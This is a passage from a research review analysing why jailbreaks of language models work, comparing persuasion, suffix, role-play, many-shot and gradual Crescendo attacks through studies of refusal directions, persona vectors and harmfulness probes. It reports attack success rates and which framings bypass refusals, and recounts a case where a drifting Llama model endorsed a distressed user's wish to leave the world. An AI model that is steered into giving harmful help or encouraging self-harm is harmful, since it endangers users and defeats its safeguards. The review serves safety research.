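Optimised suffixes almost never changed the reading to harmless. Persuasion did so for 58.4% of prompts in Llama-2, but for 35.0% in Llama-3 and 25.0% in Qwen2, so the average depends heavily on the model.

The last column complicates the case for persuasion. In Llama-3 and Qwen2, a positive reading was more common among persuasion prompts than among plain requests that the models answered. The plain requests came from a different collection and may have been milder, so the difference may not be due to persuasion. Still, the plain requests show that a harmless reading can occur without an attack. To measure how much persuasion lowers the reading, we would need to compare each persuasive prompt with the plain request it came from.

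Across these studies, the harmfulness reading falls most often when the attack changes the words of the request. Persuasion and PAIR rephrase it, and CodeAttack puts it into a different form. Optimised suffixes, DAN and the four role-play wrappers leave the request visible and add text around it, and the reading mostly remains. In Qwen2, however, nearly half of the fixed templates had a harmless reading even though they contained the original request.

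A rewrite may lower the reading by making the request milder, in which case the model has not made a mistake. Asking how burglars usually choose a house, for example, is a milder request than asking how to break into a particular one. This matters especially for the persuasion results, since Zhao and colleagues counted any reply without a common refusal phrase as an acceptance, so some of the prompts with a harmless reading may have received harmless answers. To establish request drift, a study would have to show that the reading fell while the request remained as harmful as before, and that the answer was harmful too.

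### Persona readings during successful attacks

The studies above measure in some detail how the model represents the request, but they don't measure the character it plays. Su and colleagues measured only the character. Readings on their evil persona vector were much higher during successful attacks than during failed ones, but they had already fine-tuned the model to have an evil character.

Their prompts framed each malicious instruction to suit that character, without disguising the instruction or using the usual role-play vocabulary. They tested 100 malicious instructions and counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained usable steps or code.

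The successful replies in this comparison followed a prompt that suited the character, while the failed ones followed a direct instruction. A high reading could therefore come from the prompt rather than from the content of the reply.

In the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, 19% of the attacks that used the character prompt failed. Readings for those replies would help show whether the prompt activates the evil character even when the model doesn't comply. High readings there too would suggest that it does, while low ones might mean that the reading depends mainly on whether the model answered.

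In the version of Qwen2.5-14B whose evil reading rose only after a trigger phrase, the character prompts succeeded 95% of the time with the trigger. Without it, the model refused 97% of malicious requests. This shows that a prompt can switch on an otherwise inactive character, but the two groups again differ in both the prompt and the outcome. Replies from this model with higher readings also tended to be rated more evil by a judge. That supports using the vector to measure the character in a reply, but it doesn't show whether the character or the decision to comply came first.

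The same prompts almost never worked on the original models, which suggests that a prompt written for a character is not enough alone. By contrast, the full military and security-exercise wrappers used by Chowdhury and colleagues obtained harmful answers to 82% to 90% of AdvBench requests from the unaltered Llama-3.1-8B. The rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different requests and standards of success, but the difference is large and agrees with the finding that a persona alone adds only 3.7 points to a plain request. In ordinary models, the scenario and the answer instructions seem to have much of the effect that fine-tuning had in the models Su and colleagues altered. Neither study measured whether they do this by evoking a similar character.

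## Can persona and refusal be changed one without the other?

To test whether a change of character stops a model from refusing, researchers have to change the character and see whether the model still refuses, or remove refusal and see whether the character changes.

The most direct experiment is by Zhong and Li, who steered two models towards a compliant persona. Refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that the content of a request determines whether the model computes a refusal, and that the persona determines whether it expresses one. They take the first claim from earlier work by Lee, Breck and Arditi, who found that features for the subject of a prompt feed into the refusal direction. Zhong and Li base the second claim on their own edits to the models.

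### How close the directions are

At layer 20, where Zhong and Li steered, the compliant persona direction had these cosines:

| Compared with | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| Assistant Axis | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Zhong and Li argue that steering cannot work just by cancelling the refusal direction, because the steering direction is far from opposite to it. A strong push can still partly cancel it, even when the cosine is only slightly negative. For example, a push of length 10 along a direction with a cosine of −0.18 lowers the refusal reading by 1.8. Whether that stops a refusal depends on how high the reading was before the push, which Zhong and Li don't report.

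The positive cosine with the Assistant Axis is more surprising, because it means steering towards the compliant persona moved the models slightly closer to the default assistant. By this measure, Llama lost nearly all its refusals without any persona drift.

One problem with the measure is that Zhong and Li built their axis from 88 traits, whereas Lu and colleagues used 275 roles. Another is that Zhong and Li took the persona direction from the last token of the prompt and the axis from the replies. A difference in token position can lower a cosine even when two directions track related things.

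### Where the persona takes effect

To find where the effect occurs, Zhong and Li added the persona vector at layer 20 and then removed the persona direction at a single layer. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the model refused.

| Edit | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
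| Added, direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li emphasise the recovery to 96.8% in Llama, but the arithmetic of the edit nearly guarantees it. Removal at layer 20 comes immediately after the addition. With *h* for the original activation, v̂ for the persona direction at length one and *s* for the strength of the push:

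(h + sv̂) − [(h + sv̂) · v̂] v̂ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

Removing the projection also removes the push, so the result does not depend on the strength *s*. Suppose v̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (5, 2.5). A push of 10 along v̂ moves the activation to (11, 10.5), which has a projection of 15. Subtracting 15 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (2, −1.5), the same result as removal without the push. The 96.8% therefore shows that Llama still refuses when its activation at layer 20 has no projection onto the compliant direction, but it is little evidence of how the added persona suppresses refusal.

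The failure at layer 18 is just as predictable, because removal there happens before the vector is added, so the vector passes through the later layers untouched. This would happen wherever the persona acted, so the failure does not support Zhong and Li's claim that the persona acts in a narrow band of layers.

Removal at layers 22 and 24 is more informative because some layers have already read the added vector, and anything they wrote along other directions survives the removal. In Llama, refusal recovers to 85.9% with removal at layer 22, after two layers have read the vector, but only to 49.8% at layer 24, after four. The effect on refusal therefore still depends mostly on the persona direction at layer 22, but much of it has spread to other directions by layer 24. Qwen shows a similar drop between these layers. The random control also belongs with layer 22, although the paper's introduction,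 unlike its list of conditions, places it at layer 20.

Qwen refused more often after removal of the direction at layer 22 (75.7%) than with no edit at all (69.0%). Removing the direction may therefore encourage refusal even in a model that nobody has steered. Removing it at layer 22 or 24 without first adding the persona would help test this, but Zhong and Li did not try it.

These results support a late effect for a persona added at a late layer. They can't establish that a persona doesn't change how the model computes refusal, because a vector added at layer 20 cannot change anything in layers 1 to 19. A persona in a system prompt is available from the first layer and could affect how the model processes the request long before layer 20. Testing the claim would require adding the persona at an early layer, or through a prompt, and checking whether the refusal reading in the middle layers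 stays the same.

Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction back. Adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised Llama's refusal rate to 65.5%, but adding it at layer 14 left the rate at 2.6%. They see this as more evidence that the persona acts after the model has computed a refusal.

After the early edit, however, Llama apparently neither refused in the usual words nor provided harmful help. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked 98.1% of the answers as unsafe, but a judge looking for harmful information gave them an average score of only 0.01 out of 3, compared with 0.05 for the unedited model. It's therefore unclear whether the early edit created a normal refusal signal for the persona to block. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding refusal early may cause a separate kind of failure.

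### Does "compliant" describe a character?

The compliant direction comes from contrasting two sets of eight system prompts. One set instructs the model to answer every question fully, with concrete details and no warnings. The other instructs it to withhold information, lecture the user, deflect or refuse. Neither set gives the model a name, a history or a temperament, though the prompts include references to an expert or a professional.

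The contrast is therefore largely between answering and refusing, so "compliant" may describe obedience more than character. A direction built from this contrast could be a second refusal direction with the sign reversed. Its low cosine similarity with the usual refusal direction doesn't rule this out, since Joad and colleagues found geometrically distinct refusal directions with much the same effect on behaviour.

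Zhong and Li computed directions for eight traits closer to character, including *hostile*, *patient*, *arrogant* and *nurturing*. Steering along them changed the tone of the replies as expected. But the safety experiments used only the compliant direction, so they don't show whether steering Llama toward hostility or arrogance would also stop it from refusing.

They also didn't measure harmfulness. The steering applied to every token, including those in the request, so it could have weakened the model's representation of harm after layer 20. That would be request drift caused by the edit, and it would produce the same refusal rates.

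The experiment is stronger evidence that Llama stopped refusing than that it gave harmful help instead. Zhong and Li classed 56.2% of its steered answers as "degenerate", which they describe as typically incoherent or off-topic, but the category includes every answer that is neither a refusal nor harmful. They also put 25.9% of the unedited Qwen's answers in this category, and Qwen is unlikely to be incoherent that often. On 50 harmless questions, the steered models remained fully coherent. Some of Llama's degenerate answers may therefore be readable replies that avoided the harmful part of the request.

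### Personas assigned by a prompt

Two other studies combine edits with prompted personas. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gave a model an evil persona and steered it along a direction that strengthens whichever persona is active. Without steering, the model refused the evil role and complied with none of the harmful requests. With steering, it complied with 95% of them when playing the evil persona and 45% when playing the assistant.

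The paper concludes that compliance changed because the persona changed. As evidence, it reports that steering also made the evil persona more evil when it answered questions about itself, where there was nothing to refuse. The judge's average evilness rating rose from 3.14 to 4.9.

The assistant results fit this conclusion less well. Evilness stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength, yet the assistant complied with almost half the harmful requests. Steering probably weakened refusal without producing an evil character. The persona still mattered, because compliance was 50 percentage points higher with the evil prompt.

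*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) derived a persona direction from a role-play wrapper and tested it in Falcon-Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. Role-play attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time after the researchers suppressed the persona direction and 38.0% after they strengthened the refusal direction. Doing both lowered the success rate to 17.5%. In Mistral-7B, which does use attention, the two edits together lowered it from 86.0% to 51.0%.

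In Falcon-Mamba, suppressing the persona helped little unless something else also pushed the model to refuse. Recovery was nearly complete in Llama, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Zhong and Li removed a vector that they had added themselves. A role-play wrapper also contains a scenario and instructions, and their effects can remain after the persona direction is removed.

### Moving a model back towards the assistant

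Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis to test whether restoring the default character protects against persona jailbreaks. They sampled 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a question from a collection covering 44 categories of harm. Their three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without the persona prompt, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with it. The judge's scores matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200 answers.

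Steering towards the assistant mostly replaced harmful answers with harmless answers rather than with refusals. Steering away from it slightly raised the rate of harmful answers, but the attacks already succeeded so often that the rate had little room to rise, and strong steering also degraded the text.

Refusals rose so little partly because of the questions. In the eco-extremist example, the user asks how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. This request is not clearly harmful, and an assistant can answer it without helping anyone commit a crime. Much of the harm in the unsteered answer came from the extremist character. For such questions, changing the character can make the answer harmful or harmless without affecting refusal.

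Other questions in the collection, such as one about how to ensure that a ransomware attack succeeds, are harder to answer harmlessly. Separate results for the two kinds of question would show whether steering also restores refusal when the model should refuse.

In Lu and colleagues' second-turn experiment, which used no steering, Qwen played a role in its first reply and then received a harmful question. Distance from the assistant correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. Conversations that started near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, but the rate for those that started far from it depended on the role, as with the angel and the demon. They infer that leaving the assistant persona makes harmful traits possible without determining which traits the model adopts.

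The experiment doesn't show that distance causes the harm. The role prompt was still in the conversation when the harmful question arrived, so it could have caused both the low reading in the first turn and the harmful answer in the second. The 2,750 combinations of role and opening question also aren't fully independent, because they came from only 275 roles with ten questions each.

### Removing refusal and measuring the character

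The reverse experiment removes refusal and checks whether the character also changes. Kabir and Tiganj (2026) did this with their altered versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, another version of *Behind Harmful Compliance*. They gave each model personality questionnaires covering the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

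Fine-tuning on harmful answers changed the personality scores most in both models. Reinforcement learning and deleting the refusal direction had smaller effects. After reinforcement learning, Qwen's Big Five scores stayed close to the original, but its dark-triad scores moved further. Llama's dark-triad scores shifted more noticeably. Deleting the refusal direction left Llama closer to its original Big Five scores.

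To measure harm recognition, Kabir and Tiganj asked the models whether each request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether a helpful answer would contain actionable harmful guidance. They read the judgements from the probabilities of the answer labels, so a model could not fail just by formatting its answer badly. They also found that deleting the refusal direction weakened these judgements in Qwen but hardly changed them in Llama.

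The table shows how much else changed, using percentage scores on standard benchmarks. ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise hateful text, the virtue test covers moral character, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Test | Model | Original | Refusal direction deleted | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Qwen | 83.4 | 68.4 | 82.9 | 58.7 |
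| ToxiGen | Llama | 84.9 | 83.0 | 76.0 | 43.2 |
| Virtue | Qwen | 92.2 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 80.1 |
| Virtue | Llama | 87.0 | 87.4 | 70.2 | 35.2 |
| GSM8K | Qwen | 71.3 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 9.1 |
| GSM8K | Llama | 84.6 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 0.7 |

Removing Llama's refusal direction is the clearest case of changing refusal alone. The model then complied with almost all harmful requests, but its judgements of harm and its scores on all three tests barely changed. The results for the fine-tuned models are much harder to interpret, because a model that can no longer solve school mathematics problems may give different personality scores simply because it no longer understands the questions, even if it still represents itself as the same character.

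The questionnaires are also a weak measure of character because they rely on the models' descriptions of themselves. The altered Qwen models generally rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests. Kabir and Tiganj did not read persona vectors, which could reveal a change that the questionnaires miss.

Restoring the original refusal direction largely repaired the models that had lost it, partly repaired those altered by reinforcement learning and had almost no effect on the fine-tuned ones. Adding an instruction to reflect on safety barely changed the fine-tuned Llama's compliance score, from 4.83 to 4.78 out of 5. But *Behind Harmful Compliance* reports a fall to 2.5 for the same kind of model, so it remains uncertain how such models respond to these instructions.

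Warnings in a model's answers are a poor substitute for measuring harm recognition directly. *HarmRLVR* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models often warned that the actions they described were illegal or dangerous, while models altered by reinforcement learning answered directly. The paper interprets the warnings as a sign that fine-tuned models retain some ethical awareness. This seems to contradict Kabir and Tiganj's finding that harm recognition survived better after reinforcement learning. But a model may include a warning because it learned to write answers in that form, and it may leave one out even though it would identify the request as harmful if asked.

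### The same trait under different attacks

If a character trait had a fixed effect on refusal, assigning it should help or hinder every attack in much the same way. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in seven open models in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They prepared each attack against a model with no assigned trait, then reused it unchanged after a system prompt gave the model one of the Big Five traits. Without an attack, the models gave no successful harmful answers, whatever the trait.

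The study used PAIR and two other attacks, LAA and AutoDAN. LAA searches for a suffix using the model's next-token probabilities, and AutoDAN evolves human-written prompts. The table shows the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B on 50 requests from AdvBench.

| Attack | No trait | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 4% | 2% | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
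| LAA | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| AutoDAN | 16% | 16% | 16% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

Conscientiousness raised LAA's success rate by 56 percentage points and had no effect on AutoDAN's. For PAIR, the paper's text reports a rise of 4 points, but its detailed results show a fall of 2 points, equivalent to one request. Agreeableness, by contrast, lowered AutoDAN's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%.

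The effect of conscientiousness is hard to explain by saying that the model plays a character who cares less about harm, because the prompt describes someone cautious who considers the consequences of their actions. The prompt also describes someone dutiful, which might make the model follow the attack's instructions more closely, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

The result also depends on the requests. Across all 520 AdvBench requests, conscientiousness raised LAA's success rate against Llama-2-7B from 1.5% to 53.9%. On two other collections, the rate was 0% with every trait. Strict judging is unlikely to explain the 0% rates, because Park and colleagues used a more lenient judge for those collections. It counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

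The effect of a trait also depends on how the prompt is worded. Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each trait prompt and tested them on Llama-2-13B with LAA. The traits kept the same order, from openness with the highest success rate to agreeableness with the lowest. But while agreeableness had looked protective with the original prompt, at 6% compared with 14% for no trait, it averaged 18.4% across the paraphrases, which made it look slightly harmful.

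Distance from the assistant doesn't seem to explain these effects either. Park and colleagues also tested ordinary role prompts that users had shared online. With LAA, the role of data analyst raised the success rate from 2% to 74% in Llama-2-7B but lowered it from 14% to 12% in Llama-2-13B. Lu and colleagues found analyst roles near the assistant end of persona space in other models, so we would not expect this role to change the character much. But nobody has measured its position in the Llama-2 models.

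Park and colleagues looked for an internal explanation by training a classifier on the activations just before the reply. It separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of up to 0.976, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Traits with higher average classifier readings also had higher attack success rates. Park and colleagues call the classifier's direction refusal-related, but they trained it to predict attack success, so it should follow success whatever the cause. Researchers would need separate readings for harmfulness and character to tell whether conscientiousness made Llama-2-7B misjudge the requests, changed the character it was playing or weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing.

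## What drifts over many examples or many turns?

Most of the attacks discussed so far fit into a single message. Others build up over a longer text, so researchers can measure the model after each step and see what has changed by the time it complies.

In a many-shot attack, the user fills the prompt with invented exchanges, or "shots", in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds their own request. In a gradual multi-turn attack, the user starts with harmless questions and moves toward the harmful subject over several turns, often by asking for more detail about the model's last reply. For example, someone who wants to break into a neighbour's house could write dozens of exchanges about other crimes before asking about the house, or could start by discussing the history of locks.

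Many-shot attacks usually work better with more examples. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested up to 256 examples and found that the harmfulness of Llama-3.1-8B's answers rose sharply between 8 and 32 examples, then levelled off. Newer models are also affected. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) found that, in one type of attack on models that accept images, four harmful examples raised the success rate from 15.8% to 33.6% for GPT-5.4 and from 19.7% to 39.3% for Gemini-3.5. The success rate also rose with the proportion of harmful examples, so prompt length is probably not the only cause.

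The final request in a many-shot attack has the same wording however many examples precede it, so a drop in its harmfulness reading can't mean that the request has become milder. If request drift is the cause, the gap between the readings for harmful and harmless requests should shrink as examples are added. If persona drift is the cause, the persona reading should move further from the assistant's. If a failed link is the cause, neither the gap nor the persona reading should change.

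Gradual attacks are harder to interpret because the request changes at every turn. Suppose a user starts by asking about the history of locks and ends by asking how to break in somewhere. A low harmfulness reading is correct for the early questions, and is evidence of request drift only if it stays low once the user asks about the break-in.

### The same request after more and more examples

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples. They applied principal component analysis to the activations for separate harmful and benign prompts, then plotted the activation at the final token of each many-shot prompt along the first two components.

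After one example, the activations lay among those of harmful prompts. They moved steadily towards the benign prompts as the number of examples grew, and after 16 they formed a separate cluster on the benign side. Chen and colleagues conclude that each example pushes the activation a little further in the same direction.

This looks like request drift, but some of the movement may come from having any long text before the request, because the experiment had no control with harmless examples of the same length. Every harmful question in the demonstrations also began with the same three words, and every answer was a bulleted list, so a good control would use harmless exchanges in that format.

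A test with far less context than 16 examples suggests that one harmless turn has only a slight effect. *ALTSTEER* (2026) put one benign question on a related topic, with the model's answer, before each harmful request. A detector based on refusal activations flagged 93.0% of the requests alone and 89.5% with the extra turn.

The choice of token is also a problem. The final token of a standard chat prompt belongs to the template, and activations there mostly track refusal. If they move towards the activations for benign prompts, that could mean only that the model has become more likely to answer.

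The attack's success rate also doesn't match the plot well. After 16 examples, the activations lay entirely on the benign side in both models. Yet with 32 examples, Qwen gave harmful answers to only 39.5% of HarmBench requests in the paper's main results. The paper's test of longer prompts lists 22.0% for 32 examples and 39.5% for 256. Either way, most attacks failed with twice as many examples as it took to move the activations to the benign side. The plotted request may have been easier to jailbreak than the average one, but having activations on the benign side does not seem to be enough to make a model comply.

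Even these success rates may be too high, because the classifier that Chen and colleagues used to score answers looks for harmful content in general. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* points out that a model confused by a many-shot prompt may repeat material from the examples instead of answering the new request, and such a classifier would still count the reply as harmful.

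### Do the examples act like fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues explain the steady movement by comparing the examples to training data. They argue that reading *N* harmful examples changes the model's activations much as a small step of fine-tuning on them would. Writing *g*ᵢ for the change per unit of step size that training on example *i* would cause, and η for the step size, their approximation is:

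shift in activation ≈ (η / N) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

This formula doesn't explain why the shift grows. If the examples are similar, each *g* is about the same, so the sum is about *N* × *g* and dividing by *N* cancels the increase. With *g* = 2 and η = 0.5, for example, the shift is 1 after one example and still 1 after 16. The step size would have to grow with the number of examples to produce the steady drift in the plot.

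The derivation also starts by defining the new activation as the one a training step would produce. It can show which way such a step would move the activation, but not that the model does anything like this when it reads the examples. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that context can act like small changes to a model's MLP weights, but they did not test the analogy directly by comparing the drift with the activations of a model fine-tuned on the same examples.

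Even if many-shot prompts act much like fine-tuning, the cause of the jailbreak would remain unclear, because the prompts could produce request drift, persona drift or both. When Kabir and Tiganj fine-tuned models on harmful answers, both harm recognition and personality scores changed. Su and colleagues used fine-tuning to give models an evil character.

### The same reply with and without the conversation

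Gradual attacks can succeed where many-shot attacks mostly fail. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a many-shot attack got harmful answers from GPT-4o on 10.2% of HarmBench requests, while Crescendo, a gradual attack that builds on the model's earlier replies, got them on 46.0%. On AdvBench, the rates were 10.1% and 100%. Because the results differ so much, we can't assume that both attacks cause the same change inside the model.

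Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, used five successful Crescendo attacks to study Llama-3-8B and a version trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's representations of harmful content. For each attack, they kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how many of the latest turns they included in the context. Since the reply was identical, any change in the model's activations on it had to come from the context.

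To read those activations, they trained a small neural network to tell tokens in harmful replies from tokens in benign ones, using 2,400 single-turn exchanges of each kind. It was 99.7% accurate on held-out tokens from the original model and 99.9% on those from the circuit-breaker model. These figures may be too high, because the researchers say they split the data by token, which could put tokens from one reply in both the training and test sets.

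As Bullwinkel and colleagues restored more of the conversation, the network generally classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. The largest drop usually came when they went from showing only the final turn to showing the final two. By the end, the reply was closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the network classified a considerably larger share of tokens as harmful. They suggest that Crescendo works because no single turn provides an explicitly harmful context, so the model's activations stay in the benign region throughout.

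The reply's wording stays the same, so a change in wording can't explain why it seems less harmful. But the main experiments didn't include a harmless conversation of equal length as a control. The final question of a gradual attack may also refer back to earlier turns, so it can be incomplete on its own. Restoring one turn supplies both the missing subject and extra length, and either could cause the sharp drop. The direct request has the opposite problem because it contains explicitly harmful words, and attention can carry information about them into the reply's tokens.

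Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their network may detect some difference other than harmfulness between the training exchanges and the Crescendo conversations. They regard the result as clearer evidence that defences trained on single prompts don't transfer well to conversations. The success rates support this. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the circuit-breaker version, even though circuit breakers had reduced the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%.

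In the first of two further tests on the role of the model's earlier replies, the researchers put the whole conversation, including those replies, into one user message. The readings were almost the same, and the attack generally still worked. So it seems to matter little whether the template presents the earlier replies as the model's own. That weighs against the idea that the model complies because it sees itself as having complied before, although a text can convey a character no matter who appears to have written it.

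In the second test, they blocked the final reply from drawing on the earlier replies. The share of tokens classified as harmful rose in some attacks, including one about making an illegal drug, but changed much less in others. Where it changed less, they suspect the user's questions had more influence than the model's answers.

### Why harm can look both weaker and clearer

A larger study appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) ran three automated attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B: Crescendo, ActorAttack (which approaches its target through related clues) and X-Teaming (which uses several cooperating agents). For comparison, they generated conversations with harmless goals on matched topics.

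Husieva and Alvarez read harmfulness from the user's latest message and measured how well the reading separated attacks from benign conversations. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack has a higher reading than a randomly chosen benign conversation. AUROC rose from the early turns to the late ones, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. Removing the conversation history generally lowered it, so the latest message did not contain all the relevant information. They conclude that these attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

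This study did control for length by placing the same harmful and benign goals after harmless filler turns that matched the depth and length of a real attack. It computed one harmfulness direction from those prompts, another from single prompts, and a third from the final turns of real attacks. The first two varied more across layers than the third and were less reliable in the early layers.

However, the direction from the final turns has an advantage, because it performs best on the same stage of the conversation it comes from. The rise in AUROC also has a simpler explanation, which the paper raises: attacks become more explicit as they proceed. By the last turn, an attack may openly discuss harmful material while its benign counterpart does not, and the reading could reflect that difference in content.

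AUROC also depends only on the order of the readings, so both studies could be right. Suppose harmful single prompts have readings of about 8 and harmless ones about 2, and a classifier puts the boundary at 5. If a long conversation lowers both by 4, the harmful reading is 4 and the harmless one is −2. The classifier now labels the harmful conversation benign, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found. But the harmful reading is still higher than the harmless one, so AUROC remains high, as Husieva and Alvarez found.

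A shift like this would not be request drift, because the model would separate harmful from harmless as well as before. Researchers could check for it by running Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifier on benign conversations of the same length. The two studies also measured different text, one the user's message and the other the model's reply. A model might represent a question as heading towards harm and still represent its own answer as an innocent historical account.

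Husieva and Alvarez also found a low cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and a direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones, which they use as an approximate refusal direction. This fits a failed link, in which the model still represents the harm but no longer refuses. It also fits a change of character, but they did not measure character or intervene on the activations.

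### Character over a long conversation

The main evidence on persona comes from conversations that were not attacks. Lu and colleagues had three language models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The simulated users had different backgrounds and discussed coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI, in 100 conversations per subject. The models under study had no system prompt that assigned them a role.

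In the coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range on the Assistant Axis. In the conversations about emotional problems and the nature of AI, they drifted much further away. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users. The coding conversations serve as a control, showing that length alone does not cause much drift.

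The size of the drift is less certain, since the average for each turn includes only conversations that lasted that long. If more emotional conversations tended to last longer, the average would fall in later turns even if no conversation drifted.

Drift over a conversation may also come from the user's messages rather than from a change that builds up inside the model. A model's position depends mostly on the latest user message, so it could decline steadily because each message is more emotional or philosophical than the one before. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could insert the same neutral question at different points and check whether the reading is lower late in the conversation than near the start.

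Individual conversations give some evidence that the character matters. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama 3.3 70B. The model's projection fell slowly, and Llama eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. The researchers then replayed the same user messages while capping the projection at the assistant's usual level. With the cap, Llama treated the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

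The user's words were the same, so the edit must have caused the difference. Replays of two conversations with Qwen, one about a user's delusions and one about a user's growing isolation, gave similar results. But these are only a few illustrative cases, and the researchers had used the case studies to check their capping settings.

A gradual attack may affect the axis differently. In the information-broker jailbreak described earlier, the assigned role moved Qwen away from the assistant in the first turn, and later how-to questions moved it back. Many gradual attacks end with such questions, so a reading near the assistant at that point would be weak evidence against persona drift. Researchers would also need to look at the earlier turns.

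### Examples as evidence about the speaker

Many-shot attacks can be understood as giving the model evidence about who is speaking. Each example in which the assistant complies makes it more likely that the next reply comes from a character who complies. Suppose that the odds against such a character start at 1,000 to 1, and that each example is twice as likely to come from that character as from the usual assistant. The odds in favour of the character then double with every example:

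odds after n examples = 2ⁿ / 1,000

The probability is about 3% after 5 examples, 51% after 10 and 97% after 15. Equal pieces of evidence can therefore change behaviour rapidly, much like the sharp rise in Llama's harmful answers between 8 and 32 examples. The odds are invented, so the similarity shows only that the explanation is possible.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for a belief of this kind in a model's activations. They propose that a model represents several possible sources of a text at once and gives each a weight:

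activation ≈ average + Σ (weight of source k × vector for source k) + effect of the latest token

The weights add up to 1. To test the idea, the researchers trained small models on sequences such as rolls of one of three biased dice. As a model saw more rolls, its weights closely followed the exact probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the three dice. When the researchers replaced the weights, the model's predictions moved towards those the new weights implied.

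They then applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each prompt listed first-person statements by one of three personas and ended with a cue for another statement. The researchers built a vector for each persona from separate statements and calculated the weights from the activation at the cue. With no statements, each persona's weight was one third. After 128 statements, the weight of the persona in the prompt rose to 0.95 and the other two weights fell to nearly zero. The same test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave similar results.

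The weights came from layer 6, well before layer 20, where Zhong and Li added their compliant persona to the same model. Information about a character in the prompt therefore seems available early enough to affect how the middle layers process a request.

The test doesn't show that Llama stopped representing itself as the assistant. None of the three vectors was for the assistant, and the weights had to add up to 1, so a weight of 0.95 means only that the model encoded which of the three personas was in the prompt. A model that still represented itself as the assistant would need the same information to continue the list accurately.

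Yan and colleagues also found similar behaviour in 12 pretrained models, with one exception, when the examples demonstrated a task, such as translating a word or giving its opposite, instead of a character. A many-shot attack might likewise teach the model a task, such as answering each question with a list of instructions, without changing its character. Yan and colleagues note that their evidence from pretrained models is observational, and none of their persona prompts contained a harmful request.

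### What the separate readings leave open

A non-exhaustive search of the literature up to October 2026 found no study that measures both how harmful the model judges the request to be and which character it plays over the same long attack. Existing studies measure only one of these, so they can't show whether both change together.

The drift towards benign prompts in the many-shot results could therefore have any of the three causes. The sharp rise in harmful answers doesn't identify the cause either, because the same evidence could lead a model to treat the speaker as a compliant character or to treat such requests as acceptable in this conversation.

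The results for gradual attacks are closer to a test of whether the model's judgment of the request drifts. If the same reply has a lower harmfulness reading after an attack than after an equally long harmless conversation, the model has probably misjudged it. If the harmfulness readings for harmful and harmless conversations remain as far apart as before, researchers also need a persona reading to tell whether the model changed character or the link between recognizing harm and refusing failed.

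The distressed-user case shows why the two readings should come from the same conversation. Before capping, Llama failed to recognise an emergency, which looks like a misjudgement of the user's messages. But capping corrected this by acting on the Assistant Axis. The change of character may have caused the misjudgement, or Llama may have detected the emergency and responded as a different character would.

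## Does a different character judge the same request differently?

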